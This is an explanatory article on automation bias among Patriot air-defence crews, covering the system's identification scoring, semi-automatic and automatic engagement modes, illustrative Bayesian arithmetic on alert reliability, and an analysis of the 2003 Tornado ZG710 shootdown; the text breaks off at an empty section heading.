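# Automation bias among operators supervising military classification systems

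## How crews supervise a machine that classifies targets

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. The military term for killing one's own or allied forces by mistake is fratricide. Patriot's computer had classified each aircraft as an enemy missile, and the soldiers at the consoles did not prevent either launch.

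Patriot is a mobile air and missile defence system that the US Army has operated since the 1980s. Its radar searches the sky, its computer classifies what the radar detects, and a small crew accepts or rejects the classification before launch or while the missile is in flight. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. It is a common explanation for Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, and AI tools that propose targets now raise the same concern. Whether a crew judges independently or only passes on the machine's answer depends a good deal on what the crew can see and do, and on how much time it has.

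### The people in the shelters

Much of what outsiders know about Patriot crews comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who began working on the system in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the shootdowns. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, names two key posts in the chain of command, both truck-mounted shelters full of electronics: the battery's engagement control station and the battalion's information and coordination central. MANPRINT was the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.

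A Patriot crew fires from the battery station, which is the only post in the battery with people in it during an air battle, according to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987). Nobody sits at the radar or the launchers, and the station can control up to eight launchers. Three soldiers work inside the station. One handles communications, and the other two, an officer and an enlisted operator, sit at display consoles. One console operator starts and monitors engagements, while the other makes sure that no friendly aircraft comes under fire. At least on paper, this arrangement has provided a second opinion from the beginning, though both operators rely on displays from the same computer.

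The battalion post looks much the same from inside but has no radar of its own. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes a tactical director and an assistant sitting at two consoles, with a panel between them that shows the state of every battery. They control up to six batteries and communicate with the brigade above them and, directly or through the brigade, with the Air Force. The Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) gives the doctrine for this post as "management by exception": controllers step in to prevent engagements that the rules prohibit, rather than directing each one. This is a sensible use of attention in a crowded sky, but it means that a mistaken engagement goes ahead unless somebody notices it.

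### One track, from radar to intercept

Patriot's computer steers the radar beam electronically across a sector of sky, without rotating the radar. Once it has a steady return from an object, it creates a record of it, and the object appears on the operators' screens as a symbol called a track. The battery reports the track to the battalion, where software checks whether other batteries are following the same object and sends back any identity other units have already given it.

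The next step is to work out what the object is. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) separates the questions "What is it?" and "Whose is it?", and describes a division of labour in which the radar detects and classifies the object while humans apply outside information and context. Classification, the system's decision about what kind of object a track is, rests largely on the flight profile, which is the object's path and how fast and steeply it moves. According to a British Ministry of Defence passage quoted by users of an aviation forum in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an answer to an identification query. This step went wrong with the Tornado. The Ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* reports that a Patriot missile destroyed the aircraft after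 it was wrongly identified as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions and so threatens the radar's crew.

In an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an interrogator on the ground sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. In the procedure described in the U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual for the shoulder-fired Stinger missile, no result identifies an aircraft as an enemy. If the aircraft answers correctly in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, the gunner hears the tone for a friend. If it does not, the interrogator automatically switches to Mode 3, which civil aircraft also use, and a reply there makes the aircraft a possible friend. A wrong answer, or none, means "unknown".

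An aircraft may fail to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal for many reasons. Its transponder may be off or broken, the crew may have loaded the wrong code, or the interrogator may have failed. A missile cannot answer either, so silence does not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 training manual for Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard counterpart to Patriot. The manual warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to the contact, but adds that if time is short and no correct reply has come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew may therefore classify an unknown contact as an enemy because time is short, without new evidence about it.

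For aircraft, Patriot folds the IFF reply into a score. The 1987 manual, which predates Patriot's use against missiles, sets out the scheme but leaves out the numbers, which are secret. Each criterion that a track meets carries a fixed weight *w*, positive for friendly signs and negative for hostile ones, and the computer adds them up:

*S* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

An aircraft gains points for keeping to a safe-passage corridor, for example. It loses points for entering a prohibited zone, and also for jamming or appearing suddenly if the crew has authorised those as hostile signs. Enough positive points make the track an "assumed friend" or a "friend", enough negative points make it "hostile", and anything in between stays "unknown". The computer repeats the sum every few seconds. Crews can choose among three sets of weights, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same aircraft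 on the same path may get a different label depending on which set is active.

A valid Mode 4 reply overrides the score and makes the track a "true friend". Operators can revoke this label but cannot assign it by hand. They can correct most other labels, and an identity they enter takes precedence over the computer's. In its manual, the U.S. Army anticipated that an officer may have to relabel a track as a friend when the software calls it hostile or unknown but it sends a good Mode 3 reply. The manual still makes automatic identification the preferred setting, on the grounds that it is faster, more reliable and more consistent than identification by hand and leaves operators free for special situations. By 1987, then, the crew's usual role in identification was to monitor the automatic system.

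At a few points the procedure does leave room for an independent check, a human judgement that can differ from the machine's because it uses other evidence or other reasoning. When the radar meets a certain kind of jamming, an alert invites the operator to look at the returned signal, drawn as two traces, and to say whether the target is jamming or quiet, or that he cannot tell. When two units give the same track different identities and the software cannot reconcile them, the tactical director has to decide which is right. This second check depends on a disagreement, and none appears on the director's screen if only one battery sees the object, or if every battery's computer applies the same criteria and makes the same mistake.

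Once a track has an identity, the computer determines whether it is eligible for automatic engagement, based on its label, its position and the weapons status in force. That status ranges from "weapons hold", the most restrictive, to "weapons free". The most threatening eligible tracks go into the to-be-engaged queue, which both consoles display. An operator can also attack a track by hand, but if it has any kind of friend label, he must first change it to hostile.

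After the decision to fire, the computer sends the launch command, the radar picks up the missile in flight, and the computer guides it towards the target. On the later PAC-3 missile, an onboard seeker takes over near the end. The operator's last chance to change the result is to abort the missile while it flies. He can also do this by switching off the radar's transmitter, but that destroys every missile the battery has in the air and drops all its tracks.

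### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot has two engagement modes, which differ in what happens if the crew does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the computer finds, labels and ranks the targets, but the system fires at each one only if an operator presses a button. In automatic mode, the system works down the ranked list and fires unless an operator stops it.

If the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, a tired, busy or confused crew in semi-automatic mode may still save the aircraft by failing to act, while the same crew in automatic mode will lose it. If the missile is real, hesitation is harmless in automatic mode but may be fatal in semi-automatic mode. Choosing a mode therefore means judging which mistake is more likely or worse, shooting down a friendly aircraft or failing to stop a missile.

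The engagement mode is set separately from the identification mode. A battery can identify tracks automatically while engaging them semi-automatically, and the Army normally prefers this combination. The operator then authorises a shot at a track that the machine found, labelled and put at the top of the list. He can refuse, but unless he checks the label against other evidence, such as a radio call about returning aircraft or the track's speed and height, his approval does little to confirm it.

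Hawley uses the term "supervisory control" for work in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong. He says Patriot crews gradually turned from operators into supervisors as engineers added automation to cope with faster and more varied threats, while procedures and training changed little. People in the field call the older arrangement "in the loop" and the newer one "on the loop". Hawley thinks humans are very poor at supervisory control. A supervisor must stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens, and must always know enough about the whole situation to tell that something is wrong. He thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people overseeing a complex system to do this reliably.

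He is a critic with a long stake in the matter, having warned the Army about it in 1992, but the structure of the job partly supports his view. The designers automated whatever they could and left the crew the odd and ambiguous cases, which are harder than the routine work that used to keep operators in practice.

### Why the Army automated, and where the logic came from

Patriot's automatic mode predates the threat that made it seem necessary. The system was originally designed to defend against large aircraft raids, and a battalion could hold 192 missiles ready to fire. Hawley writes that when the first units received Patriot in the 1980s, the Army instructed them not to use automatic mode. He had worked on studies which found that Patriot's rules for engaging ordinary aircraft were too "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

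The argument over automatic engagement changed when Patriot took on ballistic missiles. CSIS, a Washington research institute, dates the start of that role to 1986, when a software upgrade allowed Patriot to engage tactical ballistic missiles, short-range weapons such as the Scud. Units had the new version by July 1988. Crews have only seconds to respond to such a missile, and Hawley accepts that the steps of an engagement are too complex and too fast for a human to carry out directly. Automatic mode gained favour after crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

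A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the rules for automatic engagement from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once it was authorized to engage, the computer ran the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard because people will accept a very high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, among friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and several kinds of missiles, where mistaking one for another is much more likely. He adds that Patriot's automatic mode was a nearly all-or-nothing feature, with few ways for an operator to influence some of the computer's choices while leaving the rest to it.

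The story of the engineer is one man's recollection of a conversation, but the mismatch Hawley describes would exist whoever wrote the code. A better objection is that the US Navy's Aegis also has a mode that fires without human action and also operates in mixed airspace. Yet Kahn and colleagues find that the Navy has several sailors work on identifying each track and trains them to favour their own decisions. Judging by this comparison, the trouble lies as much in how an organisation uses an automatic mode as in the mode itself. Hawley would probably agree with much of this. He accepts that automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles attack at once, because operators who insisted on controlling each shot would fall behind.

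### Automation bias and its opposite

That case and the 2003 shootdowns are opposite failures. Automation bias, as defined above, covers both, and researchers have separate terms for them. A commission error is acting on a wrong output from the machine, as when the console labels a returning friendly jet as a missile and the operator authorises the launch. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the software leaves a low-flying enemy aircraft off the queue and the crew lets it through, although they could have seen its symbol on the screen.

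Algorithm aversion, the reverse of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement. An example would be a crew that distrusts a correct warning and holds its fire until it has checked each incoming Scud by hand. Hawley calls algorithm aversion "under-trust".

In automatic mode, omission and commission errors look alike because a crew accepts a wrong label by doing nothing. This is still a commission error, since the machine gave an output and the crew let it stand. Better training in how to question the machine's output may help a crew catch a false alarm, but when the machine misses an object, the crew has no alert to question and must find the object itself.

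### Classifiers and newer decision aids

Patriot's software classifies objects that its radar is already tracking, using criteria that people set in advance. Newer AI systems search through images, intercepted communications and other records, and recommend whom or what to attack. Both are decision aids in the broad sense of any machine or human source that recommends an answer to the person deciding. Kahn and colleagues list militaries, along with policing, immigration and welfare offices, among the places where more sophisticated AI tools have made automation bias a larger problem.

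A missile crew has seconds to judge a machine's classification, while an officer reviewing a recommended target may have minutes or hours, and so could check other evidence if the workload allows. When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the air force knows at once that it has lost the aircraft and opens an inquiry, whereas the side that attacks the wrong building or person on a system's recommendation may never find out.

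Evidence on automation bias from inquiries and operational tests comes mostly from air-defence classifiers. Experiments more often give volunteers a recommendation, right or wrong, and measure whether they follow it. Applying results from one setting to the other needs some care, because a volunteer at a desk with time to think is in a different position from a crew that believes a missile is coming at it.

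## When accepting the machine's answer is a mistake

Someone who nearly always accepts a machine's answer may be right to do so, because the machine may be good at the task. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches from US Navy aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick while the flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, because correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual tells them to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. This almost complete deference is the right policy because the computer does the job better than even elite pilots.

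The standard for automation bias is how much reliance the machine's accuracy warrants, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds the importance of the task. Whether a crew that agreed with its console nearly every time was biased therefore depends on how often the console was right, how bad each kind of mistake would have been, and whether the crew had anything else to go on.

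### How much an alert is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 track in 1,000 is a real missile and the rest are aircraft. The classifier flags 99% of the missiles, and it also flags 1% of the aircraft by mistake. It sounds as though its alerts should be right 99% of the time, but they are right only about 9% of the time. Among 100,000 tracks there are 100 missiles, of which the classifier flags 99, and 99,900 aircraft, of which it flags 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are therefore real. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

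*P*(missile given an alert) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how rare missiles are. If 1 track in 20 were a missile, 84% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct.

The table compares two hypothetical operators who review the alerts. One accepts 95% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones, and the other accepts half of each.

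| Per 100,000 tracks | Missiles | Aircraft | Share that are missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Alerts | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Alerts accepted at 95% and 20% | 94 | 200 | 32% |
| Alerts rejected by the same operator | 5 | 799 | 0.6% |
| Alerts accepted at 50% and 50% | 50 | 500 | 9% |

An operator who can distinguish real alerts from false ones raises the chance that an approved alert is real from 9% to 32%. An operator who rejects half the alerts without making that distinction halves the number of launches but provides no information about any given track. Blocking half the launches at random would have the same effect.

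The arithmetic is easiest to see in odds. Before the operator looks, the odds that an alert is real are 99 to 999. His acceptance multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which he accepts true alerts divided by the rate at which he accepts false ones:

(99 / 999) × (0.95 / 0.20) = 0.099 × 4.75 ≈ 0.47

Odds of 0.47 to 1 equal a probability of 32%. The operator's acceptance changes the odds only if the operator accepts true and false alerts at different rates. If the rates are equal, their ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, whether the operator accepts every alert or one in ten.

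The ratio does not fully describe an operator's performance. An operator who accepts 20% of true alerts and about 4% of false ones also has a ratio of 4.75, but he lets four in five missiles through. Even the careful operator in the table authorises about two wrong launches for every right one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong launch does compared with a missed missile.

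### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a track is a real missile, C_miss the cost of failing to stop one, and C_false the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft. On average, firing costs (1 − p) × C_false and holding fire costs p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice when holding fire would cost more, which gives a threshold:

fire when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed missile and a mistaken launch are equally bad, the crew should fire only when an alert is more than 50% likely to be real. They should therefore hold fire even on alerts that the careful operator accepts, of which 32% are real. If a missed missile is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17%, so the crew should fire on an alert the operator has accepted but not on an unchecked one, which has a 9% chance of being real. If a missed missile is twenty times as bad, the threshold is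 about 5%. The crew should then fire on an unchecked alert but still hold fire if the operator rejects it, since only 0.6% of the alerts he rejects are real. In this example, his judgement should decide whether to fire whenever a missed missile is between about 2 and 160 times as bad as a mistaken launch. There is no such range for an operator who accepts true and false alerts alike, because his answer gives the crew no reason to act differently.

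Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply the same logic to a person supervising an automated weapon. They express it as a threshold on the strength of the evidence. With P as the share of objects that are real targets, the evidence must favour a target by more than

β* = ((1 − P) / P) × (C_false / C_miss)

to one. With equal costs in the example above, β* is 999. The alert contributes a factor of 99 and the operator's acceptance a factor of 4.75, which makes about 470, so the evidence is roughly half as strong as it needs to be.

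A crew that believes it is under attack may therefore fire at low odds without being biased. A missed missile might kill the crew and the people it is defending, which lowers the threshold. The belief also raises p, because an alert is more likely to be correct when missiles are common. But a crew can misjudge how common they are, even if it trusts its classifier exactly as much as it should. If it thinks that 1 track in 20 is a missile when the truth is 1 in 1,000, it will treat an alert with a 9% chance of being correct as if the chance were 84%. This crew needs a more accurate estimate of how common missiles are, and better knowledge of the classifier's error rates would not provide it.

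It is harder to decide whose costs the formula should include. A missile threatens the battery itself, while a mistaken launch kills pilots from another unit, so launching may be rational for the crew but not for its coalition. Douer and Meyer note that the costs can reflect the values of the operator, the system's designers or the organisation that deploys it, and that these values may differ.

### What makes a check independent

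The ratio of 4.75 has to hold among the tracks that the machine has already flagged, which is much harder than telling missiles from aircraft in general. Suppose that, across all tracks, an operator correctly identifies 95% of missiles and mistakes 5% of aircraft for missiles, a ratio of 19. If he judges by the speed and angle on his screen, he is using the same radar data as the classifier, so the aircraft that fooled it look like missiles to him too. If he accepts 80% of those aircraft as missiles, and still 95% of the real missiles, his ratio falls to about 1.2. His approval then raises the chance that an alert is real from 9% to 10.5%.

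Operators can avoid this mistake with an independent check, but repeating a check the machine has already made does not count. The Tornado's failure to answer an IFF query gave no independent evidence, because Patriot's own criteria already included it. Calling the airbase to ask which aircraft were returning would have been an independent check, because the classifier did not have that information.

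Even a truly independent operator may add little if the machine is much better than he is. Douer and Meyer measure skill by sensitivity, the distance between the typical reading from a target and the typical reading from a harmless object, in standard deviations. If the human and the machine observe unrelated properties, such as how an object looks and its radar signature, the best sensitivity they can reach together is

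√(human² + machine²)

A machine with a sensitivity of 3 and a human with a sensitivity of 1 can reach at most 3.16 together. Two equal partners at 1.5 can reach 2.12, a much larger gain over either one alone. In practice the pair will usually fall short of these limits, because the machine reports only yes or no, not how close the call was.

From this the two engineers build a measure of how much the human contributes:

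human share = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is whether the system engages the object, Y is the machine's classification, and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The share is 0 if knowing the classification is enough to predict the engagement perfectly, and 1 if it does not help. The calculation assumes an ideal operator, who knows exactly how good the machine is and makes the best use of everything he sees. His share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as he is, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. An ideal operator with a very good machine therefore looks from outside just like one who approves whatever appears on the screen.

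The ideal operator departs from the machine more often when he and its designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, he departs from it in under 10% of cases if both use similar thresholds, but in 40–50% if the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. An officer who regards fratricide as far worse than the software's designers did would be right to overrule it often, and calling this algorithm aversion would be a mistake.

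Douer and Meyer also find that, in their model, the human share of responsibility can be the same in semi-automatic and automatic mode, because the operator gets the same information in both. This result holds only because the model leaves out time, and a Patriot crew may have only seconds to decide.

The measure is also limited as evidence of human control because it counts a person's influence on the result whether or not that influence was useful. In the worked example, an operator who tosses a coin over each alert has a share of about 22%, compared with just under a third for the careful operator. An army could raise its crews' share by making them less predictable.

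### Why operators might defer too much

Psychologists have offered several explanations for why people rely on machines more than the machines' accuracy and the consequences of errors justify. The explanations lead to different predictions, but all of them might apply to the same crew.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automation in simulated flight, describe automated outputs as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) adopt in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. An operator who uses the label "missile" as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, stops looking for evidence against it. If this is right, people will ignore contrary evidence even when it is in plain view and they have time to read it, and they should do better if they form a view before they see the label. A report for NASA by Skitka,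 in *Automation*, separates two ways this could happen. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may notice that it conflicts with the label and discount it. A reminder to check would help only the people who never look.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments and finds that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated task, occurs when other work competes for the operator's attention. If so, errors should be more common in busy periods and rare when monitoring is the operator's only job. This may not be a bias. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports Wickens and Dixon's view that operators know their aid is imperfect and choose to depend on it to save effort for other tasks. With a good aid and a heavy workload, that might be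 the best they can do.

**Shared responsibility.** People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and an operator may treat the machine as another member of the group. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the mere presence of a tool can have this effect even on people who do not trust it. In Skitka's experiment, volunteers who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.66). These correlations come from only 39 volunteers, who answered the question after the task, so their answers could equally describe sensible delegation or a cause of error. If the explanation is right, making one person answerable for the result should help, but adding a second person may not. Skitka found that two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone.

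**Loss of skill.** Operators who only monitor, as Patriot crews mostly do, get little practice at judging tracks themselves. If this causes errors, they should persist even when operators have plenty of time, are paying full attention and know they will have to answer for the result. The errors should also appear when the machine is off. People monitor better if the system hands the task back to them from time to time, one of several results that *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces in a computer simulation. But a spell of manual work restores attention as well as practice, so this finding does not favour either loss of skill or inattention as the explanation.

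In Douer and Meyer's model, the worse a person is at the task, the more he should rely on the machine. An operator who has lost the skill to tell a missile from an aircraft is therefore right to accept the machine's label. He would pass a test for automation bias, even though the army would no longer have him as a check on the machine. Training him to be more sceptical would make matters worse unless it also made him better at judging tracks.

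Alberdi and colleagues warn that some errors only look like over-reliance. Their main example is software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Radiologists sometimes did worse with it even on X-rays where its marks were correct, probably because so many of its marks were false that they had learned to dismiss them. A crew whose alerts are false nine times in ten could easily learn the same habit and miss real missiles because it trusted the system too little.

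They also describe what they call normative reliance, in which a person behaves reasonably and still makes errors because of the machine. In the worked example, only about 1 in 99,000 of the tracks that the classifier leaves unflagged is a missile, and a crew that searched those tracks would neglect the 1,098 alerts. A crew that attends to the alerts will miss the missile that the classifier missed, and an investigator would record an omission error, even though the crew had no better use for its attention.

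### Telling bias from sensible deference

One wrong launch is weak evidence of which of these a crew was doing. The careful operator in the example approves 200 false alerts for every 94 true ones, and an inquiry into any of the 200 would find that he accepted a wrong label. To estimate his likelihood ratio, an investigator would need many decisions on tracks whose true identity later became known, including the true alerts he accepted and the false ones he refused. Armies seldom have such records from combat, but simulators and exercises could supply them.

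A low ratio would show that the operator adds little, but not why. A more direct test is to give the same people the same tracks with and without the machine's label. If they can tell missiles from aircraft without the label but not with it, they are relying on the label instead of their own judgement. If they cannot do it without the label either, the problem is skill or poor data.

Skitka's experiment compared students with and without an automated aid as they watched gauges and a map during simulated flights. Those with the aid gave more correct responses overall, about 89 in 100 against 84, but missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce. Whether they were biased depends on the comparison. Using the aid was sensible, since they did better than students without one, but they could have done better still by also checking the gauges, which the experimenters had told them were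 always accurate, unlike the aid. In their defence, checking took effort, because they also had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick.

Skitka designed further studies to rule out this defence. Participants read a scenario that gave the aid's reading and the gauges' reading side by side and stated the reliability of each as 99%, 80% or 50%. They did not have to search for information or guess how reliable the sources were. A person who sides with a computer that is 80% reliable against a gauge that is 99% reliable is biased in the full sense, unless one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other.

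Researchers can also change the conditions and see whether people defer less. A person who defers for good reasons will do so when the machine gets worse, when more friendly aircraft are around or when a mistaken launch would do more harm, while a biased person will defer about as much as before. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe as paradoxical a finding from a review by Lyell and Coiera, that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. But this is roughly what one would expect of a sensible supervisor, who checks a dependable machine less often and so catches fewer of its rare failures. The finding is evidence of bias if the lapses do more harm than the saved effort is worth.

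*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) numerically compares the share an ideal operator would contribute to a decision with the share people actually contribute and the share they believe they contribute. Someone whose measured share is well below the ideal is relying too much on the machine. Someone whose share is well above it is interfering, perhaps because they overestimate their own ability at the task. The method requires known error rates for both the machine and the person, which can be established in a laboratory but usually not on a battlefield.

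An accident inquiry can establish what other evidence the crew could have reached in time, whether that evidence was independent of the classifier, and whether anyone looked at it. If no such evidence was within reach, the crew had no way to judge the label, and the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

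## The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators established fairly precisely what information the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had and what more it could have found out. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. For the F/A-18, the public has a short summary by US Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, and accounts from people who studied the case or spoke to soldiers. The crew that fired on the Tornado accepted a wrong label, while an officer at the battalion post may have accidentally triggered the launch against the F/A-18.

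### The loss of Tornado ZG710

A Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710 at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (McCarthy, 2013), describes a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway.

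The battery that fired was protecting ground troops near Camp Doha, and its crew was watching for Iraqi tactical ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The crew sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer's label determined which rule applied. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot's job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. If the computer had labelled the Tornado an aircraft, the battery would ordinarily have had no reason to engage it. Because the computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire without asking permission.

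The British board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's isolation from its battalion, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the fault in the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), the minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command held that a failure in the aircraft's transponder had led Patriot to misidentify it. The British board agreed that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch, but it did not think that a silent aircraft should have looked like a missile.

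The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. ZG710 met them as soon as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. McCarthy points out that the battalion could have ordered narrower criteria by radio and the crew could have typed them in. Someone would have had to think of this before that night, since no crew would rewrite its criteria with a missile apparently on the way.

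The board also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from this mistake. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the battery was under "weapons tight", which permits fire at any target identified as hostile. This limit is reasonable for a crew with several sources for identifying a target, but this crew had almost no such sources.

British ground staff had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but had not tested the other modes. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, and the board rejected the idea that he had turned the system off, by accident or on purpose. It concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that nothing in the cockpit showed it. There is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A British missile unit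 that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. McCarthy suggests that the unit's own equipment may have failed, that it may not have sent a query, or that nobody noted the lack of a reply. Procedures existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the airmen could use them only if they knew about the failure, and the board found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

Early reports put more of the blame on the airmen killed in the Tornado. In July 2003 Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that the Tornado had failed to re-enter Kuwait through the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. In the investigation *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battalion, recalls that soldiers in another battery first heard that the airmen were at fault. The British board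 found that the Tornado, ZG710, had followed the published speed and height procedures, but it criticised those procedures for not taking into account where the Patriot batteries were or the range of their missiles.

### One silence, counted twice

The crew's last check before firing was the IFF query, but it was hardly independent because the lack of a reply had already counted towards the computer's label. According to The Cove, the battery queried the track again before it fired.

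Suppose, for illustration, that 1 friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer a query. A missile never answers, so one unanswered query multiplies the odds that the target is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by 20. A second unanswered query adds evidence only if the first failure was temporary. If the aircraft's transponder has no power, it will fail to answer both times, so the second silence adds no evidence. A crew that treats it as fresh evidence will multiply the odds by 20 again, making them 20 times too high.

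Mode 4's failure rate is secret or unknown, but failures were common enough to worry people. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The lack of a Mode 4 reply was therefore weaker evidence that an aircraft was hostile than the crew probably supposed. McCarthy infers that the crew believed Mode 4 would be enough to identify friendly aircraft.

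Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. A Mode 1 query would have identified the Tornado if the power failure disabled only Mode 4, but if it disabled the whole transponder, the query would have gone unanswered for the same reason as the Mode 4 query.

A view of the wider airspace would have been a better check, because it would have come from other radars and other people. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The missing equipment may also explain why the codes never arrived. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board thought that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft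 without a working IFF. The other Tornado in the pair did have a working IFF, according to The Cove, so the crew would have had reason to doubt that the object flying home beside it was a missile. McCarthy thinks the radio relay was too slow for the crew to identify the object once the symbol had appeared.

### What a delay would have done

The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove gives the same figure but reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft, a period that presumably includes the repeated query and the missile's flight.

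A minute is too short for most independent checks, but the crew could have waited for part of it. The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. The new label would have come from the same radar and software as the first, but it would have added new evidence, because the first label was based on the start of a descent and the rest would have looked less and less like an attack.

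By waiting, a crew that believed an anti-radiation missile was heading for its own radar would also have lost some of the time it had to save itself. The board reported that training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their practice had dealt with generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

Automation bias therefore explains part of this loss. The crew made a commission error and relied on the label more than the label's accuracy warranted. But it had no good way of knowing this, because all its information came from the computer or the dead transponder. The only useful thing a more sceptical crew could have done was hold its fire for a while. A working transponder or narrower criteria would have prevented the alert, whatever the crew's attitude to its console. Much of the excessive reliance came from the people who taught crews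 to trust the label and then let an isolated battery fire with only one working means of identifying friendly aircraft.

The air war was so large that even a low error rate could lead to friendly aircraft being shot down. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio that the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 to 1. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but these made up 2 of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units that Hawley counts. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

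### Launchers on standby

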